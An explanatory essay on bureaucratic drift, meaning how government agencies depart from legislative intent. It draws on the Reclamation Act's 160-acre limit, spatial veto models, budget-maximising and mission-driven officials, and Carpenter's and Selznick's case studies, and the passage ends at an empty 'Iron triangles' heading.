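# Bureaucratic drift: how government agencies depart from what legislatures intended, and what has held them back

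## What is bureaucratic drift, and why do legislatures run the risk?

Bureaucratic drift occurs when the agency carrying out a law has different aims from the politicians who passed it, and so moves policy away from what they intended. An agency here is any public body, such as an environmental regulator or a central bank, that a legislature sets up or empowers to carry out laws, often by making its own rules. Most of the theory comes from American political scientists and economists writing since the 1980s, though drift itself is much older.

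Irrigation in the American West is an example. In the Reclamation Act of 1902, Congress provided for federal waterworks in the dry western states, but no landowner could buy the subsidised water for more than 160 acres, and buyers had to live on the land or in the neighbourhood. Seventy years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in California in *Congress Should Reevaluate The 160-Acre Limitation On Land Eligible To Receive Water* (1972). According to the report, Congress had wanted to break up large private holdings, spread the subsidy over as many people as possible and promote the family-size farm. The auditors looked at the largest farm operator in each of seven Central Valley irrigation districts and found that together these seven had 71,645 acres on federal water, including one with 40,404 acres.

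The Bureau of Reclamation, the agency in charge, had approved several of the ways this happened. It let an owner claim a separate 160 acres in each irrigation district where he held land. One corporation, under contract to dispose of 1,906 acres, missed its ten-year deadline, got more time from the Bureau, and then transferred the land to 26 new corporations whose stock went to its own stockholders. All the land qualified because no stockholder had an interest in more than 160 acres. The Bureau also enforced the residence condition less and less, and eventually not at all. In *Yellen v. Hickel* (1971), a trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found that the Interior Department, the Bureau's parent, had not required residence for over 55 years. "The Department cannot repeal an Act of Congress," he wrote. Appeal judges took up both the residence and the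 acreage questions again in *United States v. Imperial Irrigation District*.

### Why legislatures delegate

When a legislature delegates, it lets an agency decide, within limits, what a law will require in practice. The range of choices that the law leaves open is the agency's discretion. Economists call the party that hands over a task the principal, and the party that carries it out, with information or aims the principal does not share, the agent. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) applies this model to the US government. The principal is the enacting coalition, meaning the legislators and the president whose agreement passed the law, and the agent is the bureau that implements it. Delegation is risky because the coalition cannot perfectly enforce the bureau's promise to act in the coalition's interest without effort or expense.

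Legislatures accept the risk of drift partly because politicians and their staffs have limited time. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) argued that elected officials inevitably delegate a great deal and then lack the resources to monitor what they have delegated.

Legislatures also lack knowledge. McCubbins and colleagues think the best solution, when possible, is for the legislature to write exactly what it wants into the statute, but often it doesn't know enough to do that. To regulate air pollution, for example, someone has to work out how much damage the pollution does, how emissions affect air quality, and what it costs to cut them, and the answers keep changing as research continues. If Congress set all the numbers itself, it would have to keep revising them.

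Some legislators probably have a less respectable reason for delegating, which is to avoid blame. Voting for clean air is easy, but someone then has to decide which factories pay for it. A legislator who leaves that decision to an agency can take credit for the law and still side with a factory owner who complains about the rule. McCubbins and colleagues remark that the modern legislator's role is closer to that of an ombudsman who takes up constituents' grievances than to that of a policymaker. That is consistent with avoiding blame, but equally consistent with a shortage of time, because answering complaints takes less time than looking for problems.

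Drift also happens under precise laws. In 1902, Congress wrote an acreage limit and a residence test into the statute, which is about as specific as statutes get. Someone still had to decide whether 26 corporations with the same stockholders counted as one landowner, and someone had to check where the farmers lived.

### What counts as drift

According to McCubbins and colleagues, drift occurs when an agency implements a policy in a way that shifts the outcome away from what the coalition agreed. They consider the shift a problem only if it harms the constituents of some member of that coalition. If the people the law favoured have changed their minds, or no longer exist as a group, the politicians who represented them have no reason to mind the change.

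Slack is waste or low effort, whereas drift is effort spent on different aims. The 1987 article used "drift" for both. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) separates them and uses a model to show why the distinction matters. In the model, an overseer such as a court can only accept or reject a regulation, and sees only part of the work that went into it. If slack is the main problem, an overseer more hostile to regulation than society is can still help, because the agency has to work harder to get its rule accepted, though it puts too much of the extra work where the overseer can see it. This benefit disappears if the overseer demands so much that the agency gives up regulating. If drift is the main problem, oversight helps only by deterring the regulation altogether, because harder work doesn't correct the agency's aims. Society would then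 do at least as well either to ban the regulation or to drop the oversight.

Capture, an agency's service to an outside group at the expense of its legal purpose, is on their account one of several causes of drift. Others include how agencies select staff, officials' career ambitions, and biases in how an agency reasons. GAO's figures show that large farms gained so much in the Central Valley that it suggests capture, but they don't show why the Bureau allowed it. The residence condition might even have lapsed through lack of effort, since checking where farmers live is dull work, but somebody in the department had considered the matter and made a choice. The judge in 1971 quoted a departmental opinion of April 1916, under which a farmer who lived on or near the land on the day he applied for water did not have to stay there once the department had approved his application.

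An agency may also lawfully change its policy because the facts have changed. In 1902 Congress expected the Secretary of the Interior to determine how much land a family needed, between 40 and 160 acres. A Secretary who raised the figure from 80 to 120 as farming changed would have been doing what Congress asked, but one who went past 160 would have exceeded his authority. GAO's auditors doubted that the old limit was practicable with modern farming methods, and they left that question to Congress. The test is whether the law gave the agency the choice, so an agency can fail it even when it moves to a more sensible policy.

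Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency departs from what the legislature intended, but other scholars use "drift" to mean nearly the reverse, the failure of policy to adapt as the world changes. Callander and Krehbiel take up this usage from the political scientists Hacker and Pierson. A 160-acre limit still on the books in an age of large machinery would be drift in this sense even if the Bureau had enforced it exactly as written.

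Bureaucratic drift also requires that the agency act for reasons of its own, which is not always easy to establish. A State Department history recounts that in September 1947 the general counsel of the Central Intelligence Agency concluded that Congress had not intended the agency to conduct covert operations, but the agency conducted them anyway. *Constitutional and Legal Basis for So-Called Covert Activities*, a legal memorandum of January 1962, describes the agency as having done so almost from its inception, on the express directive of the National Security Council, which the president chairs, and with money that Congress repeatedly voted. If the general counsel was right, policy had departed from what Congress intended in 1947, but it is much harder to attribute that to the agency's own aims when its principals ordered and funded the operations.

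### Why Congress often cannot reverse it

Congress often can't overrule an agency that drifts, even when everybody sees exactly what the agency has done. McCubbins and colleagues built a spatial model to show why, in which policies are positions and distance measures disagreement. An example with policies on a single line illustrates the problem.

Put every possible policy on a line from 0 to 100, where 0 means no control of pollution and 100 the strictest control imaginable. Each actor has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and likes other policies less the further they lie from it. The House's ideal point is 40, the Senate's 60 and the president's 70. A new law needs the consent of all three. (Two thirds of each chamber can in fact override a veto, but the model ignores this.)

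Suppose the old policy stood at 20. The House will accept anything up to 60, because 60 is as far above its ideal point of 40 as 20 is below it. The other two will accept anything the House will. None of the three wants to stop short of 40, so bargaining ends somewhere between 40 and 60. Suppose they settle on 50. That is now the law and the intent of the enacting coalition.

The agency that carries out the law wants 65, so it sets the policy at 65. The House would like to go back to 50, but the Senate prefers 65 and would not pass the bill. Even if it did, the president would veto it, because 65 is 5 away from the policy he wants and 50 is 20 away. The policy therefore stays at 65. The same is true of every policy from 40 to 70, since the president would block any move down and the House would block any move up.

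An agency that wants policy at 90 cannot keep it there, because all three politicians want something lower and will pass a new law. The president's ideal point is 70, so he will accept anything down to 50, which is as far from 70 as 90 is. The new law will fall between 50 and 70, depending on who bargains best. The agency does better to set policy at 70 itself, the highest point at which the president will still block a new law.

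If the agency misjudges and sets 80, the president will now refuse anything below 60, and the three will settle somewhere between 60 and 70. They cannot return to the original 50, even though nobody's preferences have changed and all three agree that the agency went too far. McCubbins and colleagues emphasize that what legislators can agree on depends on the policy they start from, which the agency has changed.

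Their diagrams have two dimensions, with the strictness of pollution policy on one axis and the advantage it gives established plants over new ones on the other. The safe range becomes a triangle with the three ideal points at its corners. They also work through an example of a three-member chamber where two votes pass a bill. One member controls which bills come forward and passes the first law with a second member's support. After the agency has moved the policy, the first member's best available deal is with the third, and both of the original partners end up worse off than under the law they passed. Since any member might be the one to lose, all of them have a reason to constrain the agency beforehand, for instance through the procedures it must follow, rather than rely on correcting it afterwards.

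The agency can therefore drift openly and legally, moving policy to 65 if the statute is loose enough to allow it. How far it can go depends on how much the politicians disagree. If the House's ideal point moved from 40 to 60, the safe range would shrink from thirty points to ten.

The model treats the encounter as happening only once, but repeated dealings could produce more complicated patterns. It also leaves out veto overrides, which would weaken the president's protection, and the president's powers to dismiss the heads of many agencies and issue executive orders without either chamber's approval. The president may use those powers to push an agency from 45 towards 70 without a new law.

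McCubbins and colleagues offer the history of air pollution law as evidence. After the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, courts required the Environmental Protection Agency to prevent significant deterioration in places where the air was still clean. They argue that Congress had not anticipated this requirement and could not substantially amend it afterwards, because some of the people whose consent was needed preferred the new policy. This is a weak test of the mechanism, though a useful illustration, because it is a single case and the change began with the courts rather than the agency.

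The 160-acre limit ended as the model would predict. In 1971 some members of Congress proposed raising it to 640 acres, while others wanted a government corporation that could buy the excess land and resell it. In 1975, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Excess Land Regulations Finally Enforce Limits on Federal Water Project Benefits* recounts, a group of small farmers petitioned the Bureau for rules to stop landowners from getting round the limit, and their lawsuit eventually forced it to issue regulations. *Reclamation Law and the Belle Fourche Irrigation District* (1995) covers the 1982 change, in which Congress brought the law closer to the practice by raising the limit to 960 acres and dropping the residence condition. But eighty years had passed, and the Congress of 1982 may simply have wanted larger farms than the Congress that set the original limit. That would be coalitional drift,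 a change in the politicians' own aims.

### Whose intent?

All of this assumes that the legislature has an intent from which agencies can depart. The House in the example has an ideal point of 40, but the real House has hundreds of members, who vote for the same bill for different reasons. It passed the 1902 bill by 146 votes to 55, with another 150 members recorded as present or not voting. Some of those 146 may have wanted family farms, and others dams in their districts. Rodriguez (1994), in *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform*, complains that legal scholars have too often treated Congress, presidents, courts and agencies as monolithic entities.

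The idea of an enacting coalition resolves part of the difficulty by treating the bargain as the intent. Nobody in the example wanted 50, but they agreed on it, so one can measure departures from it without knowing what anyone privately hoped for. This works fairly well when the bargain is a figure such as 160 acres. But when the statute only tells an agency to act in the public interest, the coalition may have agreed on the words because it could not agree on a policy, in which case there is no agreed policy against which to measure drift.

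The calculation is different in parliamentary systems such as Britain's, where the cabinet comes from the majority in parliament and usually controls what parliament passes. When a single disciplined party with an ideal point of 50 is in office, the safe range shrinks to that one point, since the government can reverse any departure it notices. When two parties at 40 and 60 govern in coalition and each can block the other's bills, the safe range again covers everything between them. An agency under one-party government can't take advantage of disagreement among those who oversee it, so its room to drift depends on ministers failing to notice what it does or not knowing enough to object.

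## What do officials want that the legislature did not ask for?

The spatial model assumes that the pollution agency wants policy at 65 when the law sets it at 50, but doesn't explain why. Scholars have suggested that officials may want a larger budget, or more interesting and less troublesome jobs, or that they may care more about the agency's purpose than the legislature does.

### Larger budgets

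Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, listed what the head of a bureau might want: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and ease in managing and changing the bureau. He argued that all of these rise with the bureau's total budget, so economists can treat officials as wanting only a larger budget. He thought this was true even of officials who care little about money and want to make changes in the public interest. Economists at the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an appraisal of his work. His book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) became the standard statement of the opposite view.

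In the theory, the legislature is the bureau's only customer and has no other supplier. The bureau offers an entire programme for a total budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject, whereas a shop would charge by the unit.

Suppose Q units of some service are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 60Q to produce. One more unit is worth about 100 − 2Q, so each unit adds less value than the one before. The legislature does best when the next unit is worth its cost of 60, which happens at 20 units. It then pays 1,200 for a service worth 1,600 and gains 400.

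The bureau wants the largest budget it can get. The legislature won't pay more than the service is worth, and the budget has to cover the costs, so the bureau can expand until the service's value, 100Q − Q², equals its cost, 60Q. This happens at 40 units, where both are 2,400. The legislature gains nothing, but it would do no better by refusing. Output is twice what the legislature would have chosen, which is Niskanen's general result when the cost per unit is constant and the budget just covers costs.

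An auditor would find no waste in this bureau, because it produced all 40 units as cheaply as possible, but the last 20 were worth less than they cost. The bureau has drifted without slack, which is money beyond what production requires. If the unit cost falls to 40, the bureau stops at 50 units, where the value of the service peaks at 2,500. It needs only 2,000 to produce them, so the other 500 is slack. Niskanen inferred that new bureaus and those whose costs have gone up will watch their costs closely, while older bureaus and those facing a rapid rise in demand will not.

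All this assumes that only the bureau knows its costs, and that it also knows what the legislature would pay. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau finds the largest output whose cost is just below its value to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. The argument also assumes that the legislature never investigates or makes a counter-offer.

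*Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* (Gill 1995) surveys later models that drop these assumptions. In Romer and Rosenthal's (1978) model, if the legislature refuses the bureau's offer, it may get last year's programme instead of no programme at all. If last year's programme was 10 units for 600, the legislature already gains 300 and will refuse any offer that leaves it with less, so the bureau in the example can get only 30 units. If last year's programme was 20 units at cost, the bureau can't expand at all.

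*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) models a bureau that quotes a price per unit and a legislature that then chooses how much to buy. Suppose the true cost is 60 per unit. If the bureau quotes 60, the legislature buys 20 units and pays 1,200. If the bureau quotes 70, the legislature buys 15 and pays 1,050. A bureau that wants the largest budget therefore does best to quote the true cost, and the legislature gets the amount it wanted. But if the true cost were 30, quoting it would bring in 1,050 for 35 units, while quoting 50 would bring in 1,250 for 25. The bureau would then exaggerate its cost, and the legislature would get too little of the service.

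Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1985) found that a bureau chief's temptation to deceive the legislature depends on how strongly the legislature's demand responds to price. In their model, a chief who dislikes risk deceives the legislature less when it can inspect and punish. So the bureau's take-it-or-leave-it offer contributes at least as much to its excessive size as the official's desire for a larger budget.

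Niskanen later revised his assumption about what officials want. Migué and Bélanger had objected in 1974 that officials get little enjoyment from money already committed to producing the service, but can enjoy the spare budget. This is what remains after the minimum cost of the output, and it can go on extra staff, better offices or favourite projects. In the example, the spare budget is at most 40Q − Q², which is largest at 20 units. A bureau that wanted only spare budget would therefore produce the 20 units the legislature wanted, but charge 1,600 for work that could be done for 1,200. A bureau that valued both size and spare budget would produce between 20 and 40 units.

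In *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, Niskanen (1975) accepted the point and replaced the total budget with the spare or "discretionary" budget. He also made the legislature less passive. Its members can monitor a bureau, but doing so takes effort, and the monitoring committees attract members who want more of the bureau's output than the legislature as a whole does. The revised theory is more believable but harder to refute, because it now fits either a large bureau or a wasteful one.

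### Does a bigger budget reward the people who work under it?

*Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (Johnson and Libecap, 1989) tested the simplest reason for officials to want a bigger budget, which is a bigger salary. In a random sample of US federal white-collar employees, it found no significant positive relationship between the growth of an employee's agency and his pay.

The civil service rules probably explain why. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, describe a system in which pay and promotion depend on time served, a national plan sets salaries, and almost all career staff have secure jobs. Staff therefore earn little extra when their agency grows and suffer little when it is cut. The finding doesn't cover power or reputation, also on Niskanen's list, and it may not apply to governments that pay their managers by results.

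Blais and Dion (1991), in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, collected other kinds of test. Kiewiet, in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, reviewed statistical work on budgets, while other contributors studied how public employees vote, how their unions affect spending, how officials fared under conservative governments, and whether the theory applies in Europe. None of these tests quite measures officials' desire for larger budgets, because a clerk may vote for a high-spending party for reasons unrelated to his own office, and budgets also grow when voters want more services. Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, judged that most tests since 1971 had shown the theory to have limited validity.

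### More agreeable jobs

Dollery and Hamburger (1995) recount in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* that Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, set out to refute this style of theory and ended up with his own version of it. He kept the assumption that officials look after themselves, but pointed out that a bureau contains many of them. A larger budget benefits everyone there whether or not they fought for it, so each has a reason to leave the fight to others. Senior officials, who would have to do most of the fighting, also get the smaller share of the gains.

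How much officials gain from a bigger budget depends largely on which budget grows. Dunleavy separated the core budget, which pays for the bureau's own staff and running costs, from the wider bureau budget, which covers everything the bureau is directly responsible for spending. The program budget is wider still and includes money the bureau passes on to other public bodies. An office that pays pensions may handle billions but spend very little on itself. If its director argues hard with the finance ministry and wins a tenth more for pensioners, she gets no extra staff or salary.

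Dunleavy sorted agencies into eight types by how much of their budget is core spending. Core spending makes up most of the budget in agencies that deliver services themselves, regulate, collect taxes, trade, or serve other parts of government. It is a small part in those that pay benefits, manage contracts, or channel money to other bureaus. He expected officials to seek bigger budgets mainly in agencies where core spending dominates, and not always even there.

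*Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) argues that senior officials want interesting policy work close to power, in a small office with few layers and no routine management. They will therefore try to reshape their bureaus by moving the routine work elsewhere, even if most of the staff and money go with it. The book calls this bureau-shaping.

In 1988 Margaret Thatcher's British government launched the Next Steps programme, which moved work such as paying benefits and issuing passports out of the ministries' direct management and into agencies with their own chief executives. Within about ten years most civil servants worked in such agencies. If senior officials wanted the largest possible budgets, as Niskanen argued, they should have fought to keep those staff, but on the whole they went along with the change. This counts against Niskanen more than it supports Dunleavy, because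 the prime minister wanted the reform, and officials who merely did as they were told would have left much the same record as officials who welcomed it.

Dollery and Hamburger tested both theories on Australia. They compared all the bureaus in the federal budget sector in 1982–83, apart from marketing authorities, with those in 1991–92. Niskanen's theory implied that most bureaus would grow, while Dunleavy's implied that the government would break up into small policy offices and separate delivery bodies.

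Total staff fell from 248,138 to 230,030, although people working for three new state corporations outside the budget accounted for 13,415 of the difference. Only 15 of the 67 bureaus created during the decade clearly came from separating policy work from delivery. Bureaus with a larger share of core spending did not grow faster, contrary to what Dunleavy would have expected.

The best support for Niskanen's theory came from the 92 bureaus that lasted the whole decade and had staff figures for both years. Average staff, excluding the ten largest and ten smallest bureaus, rose from 317 to 371, or 17 per cent. But a bureau that governments favour is more likely both to survive and to grow, and this sample includes only survivors. Dollery and Hamburger thought the wishes of the elected government fitted the pattern better than either theory. Labor held office throughout, and staff in regulation,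 taxation and benefit payments rose by a third while defence shrank. They did not control for population or economic growth, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Dolan (2002), in *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?*, used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the American public's views on spending with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers in the federal government. Government Executive (2002) reported that the survey covered 15 programmes and that the executives were more frugal than the public on all but two, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, the public pension system, 47 per cent of the public wanted to spend more, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the executives. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which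 their own department handled, and thought public schools were a better use of extra money.

Dolan noted that the executives knew more than the public about what the government already spent, and that people tend to ask for more of everything when a pollster doesn't mention the cost. Officials may also have given the answer that sounded responsible. She asked about spending on programmes, which by Dunleavy's reasoning brings little benefit to the officials who run them. An executive could sincerely want a smaller health budget and still want six more staff in his own office. So the survey is good evidence against Niskanen's original theory but has little bearing on the revised one.

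### Attachment to a mission

Anthony Downs, an American economist, had already described five kinds of official in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). Climbers want power, income and prestige, and conservers want to keep what they have with as little trouble as possible. Zealots devote themselves to a narrow policy, advocates to their whole agency, and statesmen to society at large. Niskanen's official is essentially a climber. Zealots also ask for money, but they want it only for their policy.

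In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson said that an agency has a sense of mission when its managers and staff widely share, and warmly approve of, the same idea of its central task. They will work hard without much supervision, but they will tend to neglect duties that don't fit that idea. Wilson also thought that agency heads often care more about autonomy than growth. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of narcotics work, which would have brought him more agents and money but might have corrupted his existing agents. A budget maximiser would probably have taken the work, though one director's example can't show how common Hoover's attitude is.

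Officials acquire this attachment partly on the job, as US forest rangers did through their training. They also bring some of it with them, since someone who loves forests is more likely to want to be a ranger. Secure employment may help too. *Bureaucracy and Development* recounts the German sociologist Max Weber's view that officials gave loyalty to the purpose of their office in return for tenure.

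Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, used a formal model to argue that a legislature should often prefer biased staff to staff who share its views exactly. Governments can't easily tell which decisions were good, so they find it hard to pay officials for good ones and have to rely for much of the effort on people who care about the result. A social worker who cares about claimants more than the government does will take more trouble to find out what they need. Prendergast also found that in a range of agencies, staff who are hostile to the people they deal with produce better results than sympathetic ones. A tax inspector who dislikes evasion more than the average citizen does, for example, will search the accounts more thoroughly.

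A legislature may choose to allow some drift. A zealous tax inspector finds more unpaid tax but probably also presses some honest taxpayers too hard, and the legislature can't easily have one without the other.

A legislature may not get officials with the bias it wants. According to the 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, the people who choose to join an agency are likely to fall into two groups, those whose bias suits the job best and those whose bias suits it worst. An immigration office, for instance, might attract both people who want to keep migrants out and people who want to help them in.

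A government can sometimes pay to offset a bias it knows about. Voss and Lingens, in *What's the damage?*, modelled a government that relies on a regulator to report how much harm an industry does, where the regulator cares more about the environment than the government does. The regulator is tempted to exaggerate, so the best contract rewards it for truthfully reporting that the harm is low. The regulator still gets more influence over policy when the harm is more uncertain.

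### Which officials want what

Johnson and Libecap complained that writers on bureaucracy treat it as a single entity, when US agencies contain political appointees, senior career officials and ordinary career staff, who work under different rules and have different motives. Much of the disagreement about what officials want looks less serious once you ask which officials each theory describes.

The budget-maximising model best fits an ambitious agency head whose standing depends on the agency's size, especially where the agency spends most of its money on its own operations. It fits ordinary career staff poorly, since their pay doesn't follow the budget, and the survey evidence is against it for senior career managers. The bureau-shaping model fits senior career officials better, particularly in systems like Britain's where they advise ministers directly, but the Australian figures give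 it little support as an explanation of how government structures change.

Attachment to a mission fits professionals and front-line specialists best, since they often chose the agency for its work. The evidence for it here is mostly case histories and formal models. Nobody has run a test of it like the Australian one, so it may look stronger partly because it has been tested less.

Of these motives, however, only officials' beliefs about the agency's purpose readily explain the agency at 65. A stricter pollution rule puts most of its cost on factories, need not add much to the regulator's budget, and doesn't make anyone's job more pleasant. Officials who want larger budgets will give the legislature too much of a service or charge too much for it. Predicting that officials will make the rule itself stricter or looser than the law intended requires knowing what they believe the agency is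 for.

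## How do agencies gain the expertise and allies to act on their own goals?

A legislature gives an agency its powers and money, and can in principle take both away. Officials who want a stricter pollution rule than the legislature intended therefore need some protection before they can act. Most of that protection comes from knowing more than the politicians do and from having supporters whom politicians don't want to offend.

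### What officials know

Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master was an electorate, a parliament or a king. An absolute king was in some ways the worst placed, because all his information came from the officials. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Officials also add to their advantage through secrecy, which they defend far beyond the fields that need it, such as diplomacy. They also resist a parliament's attempts to investigate for itself.

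Weber pointed out that being indispensable doesn't make people powerful, since slave economies could not do without slaves, so officials do not always rule. A well-organised body of officials will even keep working for an occupying army that replaces the people at the top. Rulers had also learned to set up councils in which experts checked one another.

McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, replies that legislators have other sources of information, including their own staff, interest groups and private citizens. They may struggle to judge its accuracy, but they don't need to master the chemistry of air pollution, only to learn enough to tell whether the agency is serving their interests. This is a good answer where rival groups follow an agency closely and will contradict it, but a weaker one where only the agency's own staff have studied the problem.

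### Why experts come with opinions

Expertise takes years to acquire, and much of what an official learns about an agency's records, procedures and policies is worth little to another employer. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) offers a model to explain why officials would acquire it anyway. In the model, the legislature decides how far an official may move policy, and the official decides whether to learn the field. Some officials, the zealots, care about the policy and have their own views on what it should be, while the slackers care only about their own pay and effort. All of them could earn more elsewhere, and the legislature can't pay them extra for becoming experts.

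In a version of the earlier pollution example, the legislature wants a result of 50 and the official, a zealot, wants 65. Suppose that conditions only an expert can foresee are equally likely to raise the result by 27 points, lower it by 27 points, or leave it unchanged. If the legislature fixes the rule at 50, the result will be 23, 50 or 77, on average 18 points from what it wants. An expert who is free to set the rule can allow for the conditions and produce 65 every time. That is only 15 points off, so the legislature prefers to let the expert decide, even though she never produces 50. But an official with the same freedom who hasn't learned the field will set the rule at 65, and the result will be on average 23 points off. The legislature therefore wants to give freedom only to officials who have become experts.

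A rule fixed at 50 produces results that are on average 23 points from the 65 the official wants. With expertise and the freedom to set the rule herself, she gets exactly 65, which may be worth years of study and a lower salary to her. A slacker gains nothing from getting that result, so he doesn't acquire the expertise and leaves for the better-paid job.

The zealot's reward comes mostly in later years, so in the model zealots put more effort into learning when their jobs are more secure. If jobs are insecure, or there is little to learn, the legislature gets what Gailmard and Patty call a regime of clerkship, in which staff leave quickly and decide nothing important. The same happens if officials' views are too far from the legislature's. An expert who wanted 70, for example, would leave the legislature 20 points from what it wants, so it would do better to fix the rule at 50. Otherwise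 the zealots become experts and stay. The legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all", because no equilibrium has neutral experts who carry out whatever it wants.

Having more zealots can reduce an agency's expertise. A zealot who expects another zealot to replace her has less reason to learn the field, because she can leave for a better-paid job and still get roughly the policy she wants.

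Gailmard and Patty did not test their model on data, and they don't claim that Congress created the civil service for this purpose. Their argument applies only to skills that lose value outside government. A chemist whom private firms want to hire has good reason to learn chemistry even if she doesn't care about food law. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) added promotion to a similar model and found that the best personnel rules depend on whether private employers value the agency's expertise, though the rules still have to separate zealots from slackers.

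Politicians can take discretion back from agencies, but they may lose some expertise by doing so. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) presents a related model in which officials who care about policy lose motivation when the president makes the policy himself, and some quit to avoid carrying out policies they dislike.

### Reputation and many allies

Expert staff with secure jobs don't necessarily make an agency independent. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) compares three US departments between the 1860s and the 1920s, using more than 50,000 pages of documents and data on over 7,000 civil servants. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when it acts on its own wishes and politicians and organised interests defer to it despite preferring something else. Civil service reform could not produce autonomy alone, because presidents still appointed the agencies'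 leaders, interest groups still lobbied over those appointments, and Congress could still write rigid laws.

In Carpenter's account, an autonomous agency has a reputation for doing something useful that nobody else can do, and its supporters have little in common. Politicians could turn to another body if one could do the same work, and they could safely ignore the agency's supporters if they all belonged to a rival party. Mid-level officials usually build this position. According to Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), Carpenter found that bureau chiefs thought up the major new programmes and often succeeded despite indifference or opposition in Congress. They typically began with a small experiment and won over the people it served, so it already had supporters when Congress had to decide whether to expand it.

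Harvey Wiley, head of the Agriculture Department's chemistry bureau, campaigned for twenty years for a national law against impure food and drugs. Congress voted his bill down in the late 1890s and early 1900s. Wiley and his staff sent Congress data from their studies, lectured around the country, and gathered more than a hundred organisations behind the bill, including women's clubs, doctors, farmers, temperance campaigners and a national business association. Wiley and his staff largely wrote the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act, which passed despite opposition from Joseph Cannon, the powerful Speaker of the House. The same organisations later defended the bureau when its opponents tried to restrict the department's work.

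The Post Office began free delivery to farms in 1891, under Postmaster General John Wanamaker. adambrown.info's *State building through reputation building*, a set of notes on an earlier article by Carpenter, credits Wanamaker and his mid-level staff with starting programmes like this as experiments within the department. Congress at first resisted rural delivery, postal savings banks and a parcel service, citing the department's deficit. Officials reduced the deficit and cultivated farmers, reformers and the press. After the bank panic of 1907, they promoted postal savings to immigrants who distrusted private banks. Congress approved the savings banks in 1910 and the parcel service in 1912, and let the postmaster general set parcel prices. Officials were confident enough to refuse when President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to use the department's policing of immoral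 mail against their political opponents.

Other scholars give Congress more of the credit. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald argued in 1999, as Gailmard and Patty summarise it, that legislators took up civil service reform to give dissatisfied voters better service. Kernell then disputed Carpenter's account of the Post Office, and Carpenter published a reply in 2001. The history of rural delivery partly supports both sides. Wanamaker started rural delivery, but when Congress voted money for a further trial in 1893, his successor declined to run it, so for a few years Congress was keener on the service than the department was.

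The department's independence also had narrow limits. Wilson recounts in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* that Wanamaker wanted to divide the postal system among 26 regional supervisors, but his assistants were unenthusiastic and Congress refused. Wilson argues that by the middle of the twentieth century the Post Office's problem was "not omnipotence but impotence", because communities, congressmen and interest groups could obstruct changes. Officials could add services that voters liked, but had much more trouble reorganising services that members of Congress already depended on.

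The Interior Department did no better than either of the others, even though it controlled vast public lands and, from 1879, distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans in every state. Its pension officials did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted, and the department's proposals to centralise the system got no response. The Reclamation Act of 1902 gave it over $100 million to spend on irrigation largely as it chose. Within about a decade, Carpenter writes, the department had squandered the money, and Congress responded with outside reviews and tight control of spending. In 1905 the department lost the national forests to the Agriculture Department, where Gifford Pinchot had built a coalition much like Wiley's.

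The same department stopped enforcing the residence condition on irrigated farms. An agency too weak to carry out its own plans can therefore still depart from the law by giving way to the people it deals with.

Three departments are too few to establish a general rule, and an agency's reputation is hard to measure separately from the successes it is supposed to explain. Still, the Interior Department's case suggests that money, legal powers and many beneficiaries are not enough for an agency to act on its own goals.

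### Allies who change the agency

An agency that needs allies may end up adopting their aims. The sociologist Philip Selznick described how this happened at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), which drew on his fieldwork there during the Second World War. Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity, make fertiliser and develop a poor region of the South. Private power companies fought it, and its leaders sought local support by promising to work through institutions the valley already had. They handed most of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose advisers worked closely with the Farm Bureau, which mainly represented better-off farmers.

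The colleges and their allies defended the TVA, including the public power programme its leaders cared about most. In return they gained influence over much more than fertiliser. The TVA at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use and conservation, but its agricultural staff disliked public ownership and persuaded it to buy as little as possible. They also opposed other federal agencies that wanted to work in the valley, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. Selznick called this cooptation, in which an organisation protects itself by bringing outsiders into its decisions, and the outsiders then change what it decides.

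The TVA's founding law authorised it to work with farm organisations and state experiment stations, so the partnership itself was not drift. The reversal on reservoir land is harder to classify, since Congress had left the TVA to decide how much to buy. Selznick's evidence shows more clearly how the agency's own aims changed. The contrast with Wiley probably comes from the number of allies. He could do without any one of his hundred organisations, so none could dictate terms, whereas the TVA's farm programme depended on a single network.

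### Iron triangles

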